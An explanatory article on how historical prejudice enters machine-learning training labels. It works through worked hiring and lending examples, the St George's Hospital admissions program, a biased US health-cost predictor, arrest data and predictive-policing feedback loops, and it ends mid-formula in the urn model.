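# Historical Prejudice in Training Data and the Engineer's Duty to Choose a Fairness Model

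## How a predictor learns from past decisions

In machine learning, a predictor is a program that estimates something unknown about a person from facts on record. Banks use predictors to estimate who will repay a loan, employers use them to sort job applications, and American courts use them to estimate who will commit another crime after release. To build a predictor, engineers give a learning procedure past cases with known answers, and the procedure searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. If prejudice shaped the answers, the rule can reproduce it.

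Research on this problem is known as algorithmic bias or algorithmic fairness. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) defines the bias broadly, as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" along lines such as race or gender. This definition includes errors that don't stem from prejudice. Historical prejudice in training data is narrower. It means that the answers in the data come from people who treated one group worse than another, or from a society that did. The problem is older than the field, and the earliest well-known case is an admissions program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. According to the *Introduction* to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published an early study of biased computer systems in 1996, and papers on group disparities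 in prediction began to appear regularly in 2008, mostly from European data mining researchers.

There are still good reasons to learn from past cases. The same textbook reports that in many head-to-head comparisons on fixed tasks, statistical models have made more accurate decisions than experts relying on intuition. It cites a 2002 study of mortgage lending by Gates, Perry and Zorn, which found automated loan assessment more accurate and less racially unequal. The usual alternative to a predictor is a human decision-maker, who also has faults.

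### Features, labels and scores

A predictor learns from a table in which each row is one past case, usually one person. Most of the columns hold features, which are recorded facts that the predictor may use as input, such as a job applicant's exam grades, interview score and years of experience. One column holds the label, the recorded answer that engineers train the predictor to reproduce, such as "hired" or "rejected". Once in use, the predictor receives a new person's features and predicts the missing label.

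Labels differ in what they record. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. One is building a program that detects smiles in photographs, and it misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more photographs of women and the program improves. Her colleague is training a predictor on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it marks women as unsuitable far more often than men. He also collects more rated women, but the disparity remains. A second observer can check whether a face is smiling, but a rating is an assessor's opinion, used as a proxy for the candidate's real qualifications. Adding more of the same opinions does not bring the predictor closer to those qualifications. Other labels record events, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

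Many predictors do not go straight from features to a yes or a no. They first produce a score, commonly a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the "yes" label is for someone with those features. In the ideal case the score is simply a frequency. Suppose that ten past applicants had identical features and that the employer hired seven of them. Count "hired" as 1 and "rejected" as 0, and measure the error of a score *r* by squaring its distance from each label. The total error over the ten applicants is then

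7(1 − *r*)² + 3*r*²

and this is smallest when *r* = 0.7, the share of the ten whom the employer hired. The general form is *r*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*), which reads: the probability of a "yes" label *Y*, given the features *x*. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's chapter *Classification* (2023) likens this ideal score to a "statistical lookup table", with one entry for every combination of features.

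A score of this kind describes a group of people and does not show what any one of them will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a reoffending score of 0.7, which can be accurate because seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even though a particular person among them does not.

Real files seldom have enough rows to fill the lookup table. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million combinations, and most of them will have no past case. The learning procedure therefore has to generalise from the cases it has. One simple method is linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The textbook's hiring example uses two features, college grades and an interview score. The label is the average performance review after two years in the job, and the weights are chosen so that the sum comes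 as close as possible to it. More elaborate methods can fit more complicated patterns, but they also search for a rule with a small error on the labels.

Engineers hold back some of the rows to test whether the rule works on new people. Suresh and Guttag describe the usual practice, in which engineers train the predictor on one part of the data, compare versions of it on another, and leave a last part, the test data, untouched until the end. The error on the test data is then a sound estimate of the error on new cases, provided that the new cases resemble the old ones. The labels in the test data normally come from the same source as those in the training data. If that source is a panel's past decisions, a good test result means that the predictor agrees closely with the panel, whether or not the panel decided well.

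### From scores to decisions

Someone still has to turn scores into decisions, and the two common ways are a threshold and a ranking. With a threshold, everyone above a certain score gets a yes. Where the threshold should lie depends on what mistakes cost. Let a false positive (a yes where the label is no) cost *c*₁, and let a false negative (a no where the label is yes) cost *c*₂. For a person with score *r*, saying yes has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*c*₁ and saying no has an expected cost of *r* × *c*₂. Yes is the cheaper answer whenever

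*r* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If both mistakes are equally serious, the threshold is 1/2, and with an ideal score no other rule makes fewer errors. If an employer considers a bad hire four times as serious as a missed good one, the threshold rises to 0.8. The employer has to decide how serious each mistake is, because the past cases don't determine it.

A ranking suits an employer with a fixed number of posts, who hires the highest-scoring applicants until the posts are filled. The textbook's hiring example works this way, so the cutoff depends on the number of posts and on who else applied.

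Accuracy, the share of cases in which the prediction matches the label, is the most familiar measure of success, but it can mislead. The *Classification* chapter notes that a predictor that forecasts no fatal road accident for anyone will be right about almost everybody but useless for assessing risk. Engineers therefore usually report false positives and false negatives separately, and anyone interested in fairness will want both figures for each group.

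### Protected attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including age, disability, race, religion or belief, and sex, and American law has a similar list. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying to everyone a rule that puts people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

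The nearest American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a note from the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that a US Justice Department opinion of June 2026 challenges the constitutionality of the long-standing official reading of the disparate-impact rules.

### A hiring example

A hypothetical employer has a file on 2,000 past applicants for one kind of job. Half belong to group A and half to group B, which differ in a protected attribute. The job requires a credential, which 500 applicants in each group hold. A panel of managers read the applications and made the decisions.

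| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with the credential | 500 | 500 |
| Hired, with the credential | 500 | 300 |
| Rejected, with the credential | 0 | 200 |
| Hired, without the credential | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected, without the credential | 500 | 500 |

The employer now wants a predictor to replace the panel. The label is "hired", and the features on file are the credential and the group, though the engineers may leave out the group. The panel hired 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Among applicants with the credential, it hired 100% of group A and 60% of group B. A predictor that rejected everyone would match the panel's decisions in 1,200 of the 2,000 cases, so a useful predictor must be more than 60% accurate.

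The file has no columns for the panel's reasons or for how well anyone did, or would have done, in the job. A learning procedure can therefore learn who makes a good employee only from the panel's decisions.

### The argument

Researchers, lawyers and philosophers have used facts like these to draw a conclusion about engineers' duties. The full argument is below.

1. The people who made past decisions were prejudiced against some groups.
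2. Their decisions became the labels on which engineers train predictors.
3. A predictor that reproduces those labels accurately also reproduces the prejudice in them.
4. Leaving the protected attribute out of the features does not cure this. (Engineers call the practice blindness, or fairness through unawareness.)
5. The data do not show which differences between groups come from injustice, so no calculation on the data alone can settle what to correct.
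6. Someone therefore has to choose an assumption about this, state it openly and compensate for past bias, and the task falls to the engineers who build the predictor.

A fairness criterion is a measurable condition on the predictor's results, such as equal selection rates for both groups. A fairness model is an explicit assumption about which recorded group differences come from injustice, together with the fairness criterion that follows from it. Compensation is any deliberate change that engineers make to the labels, data, training or thresholds to offset past bias. In the hiring example, an engineer who assumes that prejudice alone explains the 200 rejections of B applicants with the credential might change their labels to "hired". Another engineer with the same file who assumes that the panel had good grounds would leave the labels alone.

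*Counterfactual Fairness*, by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), comes closest to stating the whole argument in a single work. They observe that earlier decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and policing were often unfairly biased against particular groups, and infer that predictors "must account for this". In their view, leaving out the protected attribute is not enough, because other features can carry the same information. They also acknowledge that a practitioner, a lawmaker or a judge may find it hard to decide which definition of fairness to use, and that the wrong one can increase discrimination. Their own remedy is a causal model, a set of equations for how a person's group affects the other recorded facts about them, which lets engineers compensate for the social bias. They acknowledge that such a model needs strong assumptions, some of which could not be tested even by an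 experiment on every variable.

The steps need different kinds of support. Whether a given panel was prejudiced and whether its decisions became labels are factual questions to settle case by case. The claim about accurate predictors is statistical. *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing* (2022) makes the strong claim that if past decisions were unfair, a powerful learning procedure will pick up the pattern and mimic the earlier decision-maker's preferences. But whether this claim holds depends on what the label is and what the engineers do with the score.

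The final step is a moral claim that statistics alone cannot establish. Someone could accept every earlier claim and still hold that a predictor's only job is to match the record. The textbook's *Introduction* asks instead whether those who build such systems "have an obligation to question the data". Kusner and colleagues answer that a modeller must consider the social effects of the work as well as its accuracy.

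Whether engineers in particular should make this choice is a further question. Suresh and Guttag take the case of image searches for "CEO" in 2018, when women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They would have a range of stakeholders, including the people the results affect, judge whether the pictures should match that figure. On that view, an engineer carries out a choice that others help make. The *Classification* chapter allows that where people cannot agree on an adequate label, it may be right to stop using this kind of learning for the task.

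## How past prejudice gets into the training labels

Training labels can be people's decisions, measurements that stand in for something harder to measure, or events that someone noticed and recorded. Prejudice gets into each differently, and engineers who want to remove it have to know which kind of label they have.

### Decisions as labels

When the label is a past decision, any prejudice behind that decision enters the training data. The usual example is the admissions program at St George's, although later accounts disagree about how it worked.

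The school received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. Staff interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those they interviewed, so most unsuccessful applicants were rejected when an assessor first read their form. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and himself an assessor, wrote a program to take over this first reading. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies in how staff assessed the forms. In 1979 the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, reports a 90–95% correlation between the program's gradings and the assessors'. IEEE Spectrum reports a different measure, that the program agreed with the assessors 90 to 95% of the time.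 By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

The national application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost three points on average.

Two senior lecturers, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke and the clinical pharmacologist Joe Collier, exposed the program. They had already published a paper in 1986 on racial and sexual discrimination in student selection at London medical schools, according to City St George's' *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke*. Collier writes in a blog post that late that year he passed an office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was entering application forms. He asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man and then as a non-Caucasian woman. The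 score rose from 19, which earned an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports, though IEEE Spectrum describes them as deductions and in Collier's account a high score counted against the applicant. The next day, Burke and Collier wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law at the time.

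The Commission's report, published on 25 February 1988, found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, gives the figure as up to 60 non-Caucasian applicants in one year. The Commission decided not to serve a formal notice on the school. According to Hansard (1988), a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures. The school scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had earlier turned down.

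Accounts conflict on who knew about the penalties. According to Younge, the school said that it had no idea the program contained a racial element and that nobody raised the point when staff reviewed it. According to an internal memo cited by Collier, Evans raised concerns in 1984 and his line manager told him to keep them confidential. The Commission criticised the many staff who did not know what the program contained and those who knew but failed to report it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection by computer find out what the program does.

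The make-up of the student body would not have alerted anyone to the program's bias. About 12% of the school's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge's explanation is that many non-Caucasian applicants whom the program had marked down later got the required exam grades and entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places. About 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants.

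Accounts differ most on whether the program learned its penalties or Franglen wrote them in. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes the admission files of earlier years as training data that showed the program which characteristics went with admission. This makes the program sound like modern machine learning. But according to the Commission's own report, quoted at length in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022), Franglen watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program so that it "aimed to mimic the judgements of the selectors". He consciously gave negative weights to "female" and "non-Caucasian" to bring its results closer to theirs.

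Franglen therefore fitted the program to past decisions by hand, changing the weights, comparing the results with the panel's and changing the weights again, much as a learning procedure does automatically. The case is good evidence that using past decisions as the standard for a program can carry prejudice into it, but weak evidence that a learning procedure would find such penalties without help, because a person entered them at St George's. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin later used GRADE, a system that did learn from past admissions, to help screen PhD applicants in the 2013 to 2019 admissions cycles. The AI Incident Database lists GRADE because of concerns about bias.

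Franglen's weights also don't explain why the selectors marked some people down. They might have seen something in the forms that the exam grades left out. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, examined this possibility nationally by following 6,901 people who applied to study medicine in 1990. After they allowed for qualifications and some other differences, white applicants' odds of acceptance were 1.46 times those of applicants from ethnic minorities. Teachers' predictions of exam grades were equally reliable for both groups, but a good prediction was more likely to win a white applicant an offer. Once the analysis accounted for whether an applicant had a European surname, ethnic origin made no further difference. A surname reveals nothing about aptitude, so the researchers concluded that selectors were using it to identify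 ethnic origin and discriminate.

Evidence that selectors somewhere discriminated against some group doesn't establish that a particular file contains the same prejudice, which is a reason to check each case separately. In the same research, the disadvantage was statistically clear at only 12 of the 28 British medical schools, and it had shrunk since 1986, when the odds ratio was 2.7. McManus and colleagues found no disadvantage for women, and neither did earlier studies of applicants from 1981 and 1986, even though the Commission found sex discrimination at St George's.

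The decisions recorded in training labels can come from ordinary users as well as officials. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a 2013 finding that Google searches for names that sounded African-American brought up more advertisements suggesting the person had an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names did. They presume this happened because Google's system favoured the advertisements that people clicked on most. If so, the labels were the clicks of many users who did not think they were deciding anything.

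### Outcomes that stand in for something else

An employer that distrusts its panel could instead train a predictor on what happened after hiring, but it would then have to define a good employee. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, imagines a company that chooses "rarely late". If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, live further out and depend on unreliable transport, they will be late more often, even if they do the job better than their colleagues. The attendance records are accurate and contain no prejudiced opinions, but using punctuality to define a good employee puts these workers at a disadvantage.

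The best-known real case is in American health care. Health systems run programs that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many systems use commercial predictors to find the patients who need the help most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used predictor of this type. Its label was the cost of a patient's health care, which stood in for how much care the patient needed.

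The researchers found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The score did not reflect need equally well in both groups because the health system spent less on Black patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that when access to care is unequal, White people are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick members of racial minorities, and so have higher costs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that insurance, referral patterns and how readily clinicians respond to a patient also affect costs.

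Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients who receive extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. By that estimate, the predictor identified fewer than half of the Black patients it should have.

The researchers then took the result to the company that made the predictor. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that the company confirmed the bias on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a different label. The new label combined predicted cost with the number of active chronic conditions a patient was predicted to have, as an indicator of health. This cut the bias by 86% on one measure. The predictor's features and purpose could stay the same because the main fault was in the label.

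Ordinary testing would not have found this fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the predictor forecast costs equally well for Black and White patients, so comparing its accuracy in the two groups would have shown no problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional check of the measure itself, as a reliable and well-measured record of the care that people used. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem only because they had separate information about the patients' health, and the file in the hiring example contains nothing comparable.

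*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the study's findings come from a single algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. The company's own check largely answers that worry for this product, but not for its competitors. The improved label may also have flaws. A chronic condition appears in a file only after someone diagnoses it, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement, social context and scarce resources as well as disease. If Black patients see doctors less often, a count of their diagnoses could also understate how ill they are, though presumably by less than cost does.

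### Events that someone has to notice

Many labels have this weakness. They record an event, and the event enters the record only if someone was there to notice it. Suresh and Guttag give two examples, arrests used as a proxy for crime and prescriptions for pain medication used as a proxy for pain. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the chance that a person has an arrest on file is

P(arrested) = P(offended) × P(caught, given that they offended)

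Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 100 commit an offence in a given year. Police patrol one heavily and catch half of its offenders, but catch only a fifth in the other. The arrest records will show 50 arrests in the first neighbourhood and 20 in the second, and a predictor trained on them will rate residents of the first as two and a half times as likely to offend. This can happen without any officer lying or arresting an innocent person. If the police watch a neighbourhood closely because of who lives there, that choice shapes the labels, and predictions that send still more officers there can widen the gap in arrests.

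An engineer can't correct arrest records using the records alone. Fifty arrests could mean that 100 people offended and police caught half of them, or that 50 people offended and police caught them all. To tell these apart, the engineer needs information about offending that doesn't depend on the police.

### Historical bias, label bias and unrepresentative sampling

People use the phrase "biased data" for several different faults, and the cases above contain more than one of them.

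Label bias is a systematic gap, differing between groups, between the recorded label and what it is meant to measure. Call the recorded label *Y*, the thing it is meant to measure *T*, and the person's group *G*. There is label bias if, for some value of *t*,

P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = *t*, *G* = A) ≠ P(*Y* = 1 | *T* = *t*, *G* = B)

Label bias here means that people who are truly alike in the respect that matters receive a "yes" at different rates depending on their group. Suppose every applicant with the credential in the hiring example would have done the job well. Then the panel said yes to 500 of 500 good candidates in group A, a rate of 1, and to 300 of 500 in group B, a rate of 0.6. Careless errors that affect both groups equally would make the labels less reliable, but they would not be label bias.

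A sample is unrepresentative when its rows don't resemble the people on whom the predictor will be used, even if every label is right. Suresh and Guttag's example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs. About 45% of them come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and predictors trained on ImageNet do worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in photographs from India or Pakistan. Even a representative sample may contain too few rows to learn from for a group that makes up 5% of the population. Collecting more cases from the group with too few rows helps, as it did with the smile detector.

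Historical bias is past or present injustice that data reflects. Suresh and Guttag stress that it can exist even with perfect measurement and sampling. If poorer neighbourhoods really do have more crime, and injustice made them poor, then a flawless record of every offence would still have historical bias. Label bias means that the labels are wrong about something, whereas calling data historically biased is a moral judgement about how the facts came about.

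These faults can occur together, and the same column can be faulty for one purpose but not for another. The hospital costs were correct to the dollar, but they had label bias as a measure of need, and the unequal access to care reflected in them was a historical bias. An insurer that only wanted to forecast next year's spending could use the same column without label bias, because cost would be what it wanted to predict.

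Researchers also classify some cases differently. Zuiderveen Borgesius discusses police records under biased sampling, whereas Suresh and Guttag treat arrests as a measurement problem. Both can be correct, depending on what each row of the data represents. If each row is a known offence, heavy patrols add too many rows from one neighbourhood, which is a sampling problem. If each row is a resident marked "arrested" or "not arrested", the data covers the right people but some of the labels are misleading, which is a measurement problem.

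### An accurate record of past exclusion

Lending is a harder test of these definitions. For much of the twentieth century, American lenders refused or restricted loans in neighbourhoods where minorities lived, a practice called redlining. Families shut out this way had less chance to build wealth, and a household without savings is more likely to miss payments when someone loses a job. Suppose a bank has lent to 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 900 repaid in the first group but only 800 in the second, which had been shut out. Assume that the exclusion explains the whole difference, that the bank recorded every payment correctly, and that future applicants will resemble past borrowers.

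If the label is meant to measure repayment, this file has no label bias, because everyone marked "repaid" did repay and everyone marked "defaulted" did not. We also assume that the sample is sound. The remaining bias is historical, because the file accurately records who repaid, but the difference it records results from an injustice.

The file does have label bias if the label ought to show who would have repaid had the exclusion never happened. On that definition, 100 of the 200 defaults in the excluded group count as errors. But the bank can't tell which 100 borrowers to relabel, because nobody has observed what would have happened without the exclusion, and the figure of 100 came from an assumption about causes, not from the payment records. Relabeling would also have a different effect here than in the hiring example. Changing a rejected applicant's label to "hired" could make it more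 accurate, because the applicant might have done the job well. A borrower who defaulted did fail to repay, so changing that label to "repaid" would mislead the bank about its losses.

Accurate group figures can still harm individuals. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, observes that a credit model can maximise profit overall while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants because of redlining in its training data. In the example, suppose the bank knows only which neighbourhood each applicant lives in, each group lives in its own neighbourhood, and the bank lends only to people with a score above 0.85. It will then refuse everyone in the excluded group, including the 800 in every 1,000 who would have repaid.

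Either kind of bias could be hidden in the hiring file. The panel may have rejected 200 qualified B applicants out of prejudice, in which case the labels are wrong about who could do the job. Or the panel may have judged correctly that these applicants would struggle, because other employers had kept them out of the junior posts where people learn the work. The labels would then be right, and the injustice would have happened before they applied. The employer could find out which explanation fits better by giving a random selection of these applicants a trial in the job. If they struggled, however, the trial would not show whether they had been treated unjustly before applying.

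## Why an accurate predictor repeats the discrimination in its data

The panel rejected 200 B applicants who had the credential, and a learning procedure treats those rejections as correct answers, whatever caused them.

### What the best score estimates

For ten applicants with identical features, seven of them hired, the best score was 0.7. The same reasoning works for any share *p* of "yes" labels. The average squared error of a score *r* is

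*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on *r*. It is the error that even the best predictor makes, because people with identical features received different labels. The term before it is zero only when *r* = *p*, so the best score is *p*. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) states the general result that, under squared error, the best prediction is always the average label among people with the same features. The same score is best under logarithmic loss, another common measure of error, which the textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) covers.

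Merit appears nowhere in this calculation. When the label is "hired", *p* is the chance that the panel said yes, and that chance mixes two things. If the panel never hired anyone unqualified but overlooked some qualified people, then

P(hired | features) = P(qualified | features) × P(hired | qualified, features)

The first factor on the right describes the applicants and the second describes the panel, but the predictor estimates only their product. For B applicants with the credential, the product is 0.6. The file fits two explanations equally well. Either all of them were qualified and the panel passed over 40% (1.0 × 0.6), or 60% were qualified and the panel recognised every qualified applicant (0.6 × 1.0).

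*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) models the case where the panel was at fault. In the model, earlier decision-makers recognised qualified members of a disadvantaged group only with probability *β*, so every score in that group shrinks to *β* times its proper value. If a firm hires applicants who score above a cutoff *c*, members of that group therefore need a true chance of being qualified above *c*/*β*. With *β* = 0.6 and a cutoff of 0.5, a B applicant needs a chance of 0.83, while an A applicant needs 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.8, a B applicant would need a chance of 1.33, which is impossible, so the firm would hire nobody from group B.

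Liao and Naghizadeh also prove that the firm loses money, because it rejects people it would have profited from hiring. But its decisions about the other group don't change. They point out that a firm with few applicants from the disadvantaged group therefore has little financial reason to correct the data.

### How the decision rule copies, amplifies or removes a gap

Suppose the employer's predictor is allowed to use both features in the file, the credential and the group. The best scores are 1.0 for A applicants with the credential, 0.6 for B applicants with it, and 0 for everyone without it. If the employer applies these scores to the same 2,000 people, the results depend heavily on the decision rule.

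| Decision rule | Hired from A | Hired from B | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's own decisions | 500 | 300 | 100% |
| Highest scores, 800 places | 500 | 300 | 88% |
| Highest scores, 500 places | 500 | 0 | 85% |
| Every score above 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 90% |

With 800 places, the employer takes all 500 A applicants with the credential and has 300 places left for 500 B applicants, who all have the same score. If it draws lots among them, it reproduces the panel's totals. With 500 places, it hires only A applicants, although B applicants made up three-eighths of the panel's hires. If it instead uses a score threshold of 0.5, it hires everyone with the credential, and the gap between the groups disappears.

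The threshold rule, which removes the gap, also agrees with the panel most often. The lottery matches the panel's totals, but on average only 180 of its 300 hires from group B are people the panel hired. However, the threshold helps group B only because their score of 0.6 is above one half. If the panel had hired 200 of the 500 B applicants with the credential, their score would be 0.4 and the same threshold would reject them all.

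*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example in which the threshold makes the bias worse. In a set of photographs of female health workers, two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. A predictor that always picks the most likely label will call every woman a nurse. A predictor that picks labels at random in the recorded proportions will label about one-third of the women doctors, though often the wrong ones.

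An accurate predictor's scores therefore always reproduce the prejudice in its labels, which here is the panel's different treatment of the two groups. Decisions based on those scores can copy that difference, enlarge it or erase it, depending on how the employer sets the number of places, the threshold and the rule for breaking ties.

### Why testing does not reveal the fault

Now suppose that the panel was prejudiced and that all 1,000 applicants with the credential could have done the job. A predictor that selects exactly those 1,000 people makes no mistakes. Measured against the panel's labels in the test data, however, it is wrong about 200 of the 2,000 applicants, so its accuracy is 90%. A second predictor that somehow identified and rejected the same 200 people as the panel would score 100%, and engineers who compared the two on accuracy would choose it.

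Comparing error rates between the groups would also mislead an auditor who trusted the labels. Among applicants the panel rejected, the faultless predictor selects 200 of 700 in group B and none of 500 in group A, so the auditor would conclude that it was too generous to group B.

Another common test is calibration. A score is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the people who score 0.6 receive a "yes" label. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that the best score passes this test within each group when the predictor can use group membership. In the hiring example, the score passes because the panel did hire 60% of the B applicants who now score 0.6. The hospital-cost predictor predicted costs with similar accuracy for Black and White patients.

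Researchers call this the "biased ruler" effect. Two recent experiments have measured it in image segmentation, the task of outlining an object in a picture. Segmentation suits the question because researchers can compare flawed outlines with careful ones of the same object, whereas they can't find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used breast scans from a public collection of 1,506 cancer patients. Each scan came with two outlines of the tumour, one by expert radiologists and one by a program that did worse on younger patients. The researchers trained a predictor on the experts' outlines and scored it from 0 to 1 by how closely its outlines overlapped with a reference. With the experts' outlines as the reference, the average scores of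 the best-served and worst-served age groups differed by 0.0399. Using the program's outlines as the reference overstated this gap by 40%, at 0.0559. When the researchers trained a predictor on the program's outlines instead, the gap measured against the experts' outlines grew by 66%, to 0.0661. Flawed labels explain only part of this gap, since a gap existed even with expert labels, and the younger patients' tumours were larger and more varied in size.

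Testing a predictor against biased labels can exaggerate its unfairness or understate it. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women, leaving the men's unchanged. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the gap in accuracy between men and women was 11.4 percentage points when measured against the flawed outlines, but 5.5 when measured against the originals. With three-quarters shrunk, the measured gap fell to 10.0 while the true gap rose to 17.0. Someone with only the flawed outlines would have thought the predictor was becoming fairer. An engineer therefore can't correct for biased labels by assuming that they always exaggerate the gap or always understate it.

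Some researchers try to find the wrong labels from the data alone. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled 20% of the nines in a set of handwritten digits as fours, then estimated how much each training image contributed to mistakes on test images. Their method found almost 90% of the false labels and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. The conditions were favourable because a nine labelled "four" still looks like a nine, and the researchers could trust the test labels, which they had left unchanged. But in the hiring file, the 200 rejected B applicants have exactly the same features as the 300 whom the panel hired, and the test labels come from the same panel. Parikh and colleagues found that their method for auditing face outlines worked less well once they had shrunk every woman's outline, because the predictor had learned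 the errors as the normal pattern.

### Decisions that create the next labels

Employers usually retrain a predictor after adding recent decisions to its training data, so that data comes to include the predictor's own output. Suppose a second set of 2,000 applicants has the same make-up as the first, and the employer adds its decisions about them to the old data.

If the employer had 500 places, it hired none of the 500 new B applicants with the credential. The file now shows 300 hired out of 1,000, and their score drops from 0.6 to 0.3. If the employer then switched to a threshold of 0.5, it would reject them all, although the same threshold would have removed the gap a round earlier. If it had 800 places, the file shows 600 hired out of 1,000 and the score stays at 0.6. If it used the threshold from the start, the file shows 800 hired out of 1,000 and the score rises to 0.8. The loop thus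 pushes the score further in whichever direction the decision rule was already moving it.

The loop doesn't correct wrongful rejections. Liao and Naghizadeh observe that a firm that rejects a qualified person never sees that person work, so it never collects the evidence that would show the label was wrong.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a loop can drift. Suppose that each round adds *m* new cases labelled by people and *k* labelled by the predictor, and that training on any data set adds at most *δ* to the bias already in it. The predictor's bias then never differs from that of the original human labels by more than

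*δ*(*m* + *k*) / *m*

With equal numbers of human and machine labels, the limit is 2*δ*, and with nine machine labels for every human one, it is 10*δ*. If an employer has replaced its panel entirely, *m* = 0 and the formula sets no limit. Fresh human labels keep the bias from growing but do not remove it, because they contain whatever bias the people had at the start.

Such loops also occur outside hiring. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts them into five kinds by which part of the decision process the decision feeds back into. Researchers have studied them most closely in policing.

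### Predictive policing

Predictive policing programs forecast where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, had an algorithm that used only the type, place and time of past crimes. The algorithm used mathematics from earthquake research and treated each crime as temporarily making others nearby more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks.

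Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared police records from 2010 with an independent estimate of where drug users lived, built from census-like population data and a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011. Its predictions would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing about twice as often as white residents, although estimated drug use was similar across races.

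Because the patrols in this first simulation did not change the records, the result shows copying rather than feedback. In the second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places and its forecasts for everywhere else then grew steadily.

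Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each day the officer draws a ball, goes to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. Let *n* be the number of balls of each colour and *λ* the chance of finding a crime on a visit. When a new ball goes in, the chance that it is an A ball is

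*n*ₐ*λ*ₐ / (*n*ₐ*λ*ₐ + *n*ᵦ*λ*ᵦ)

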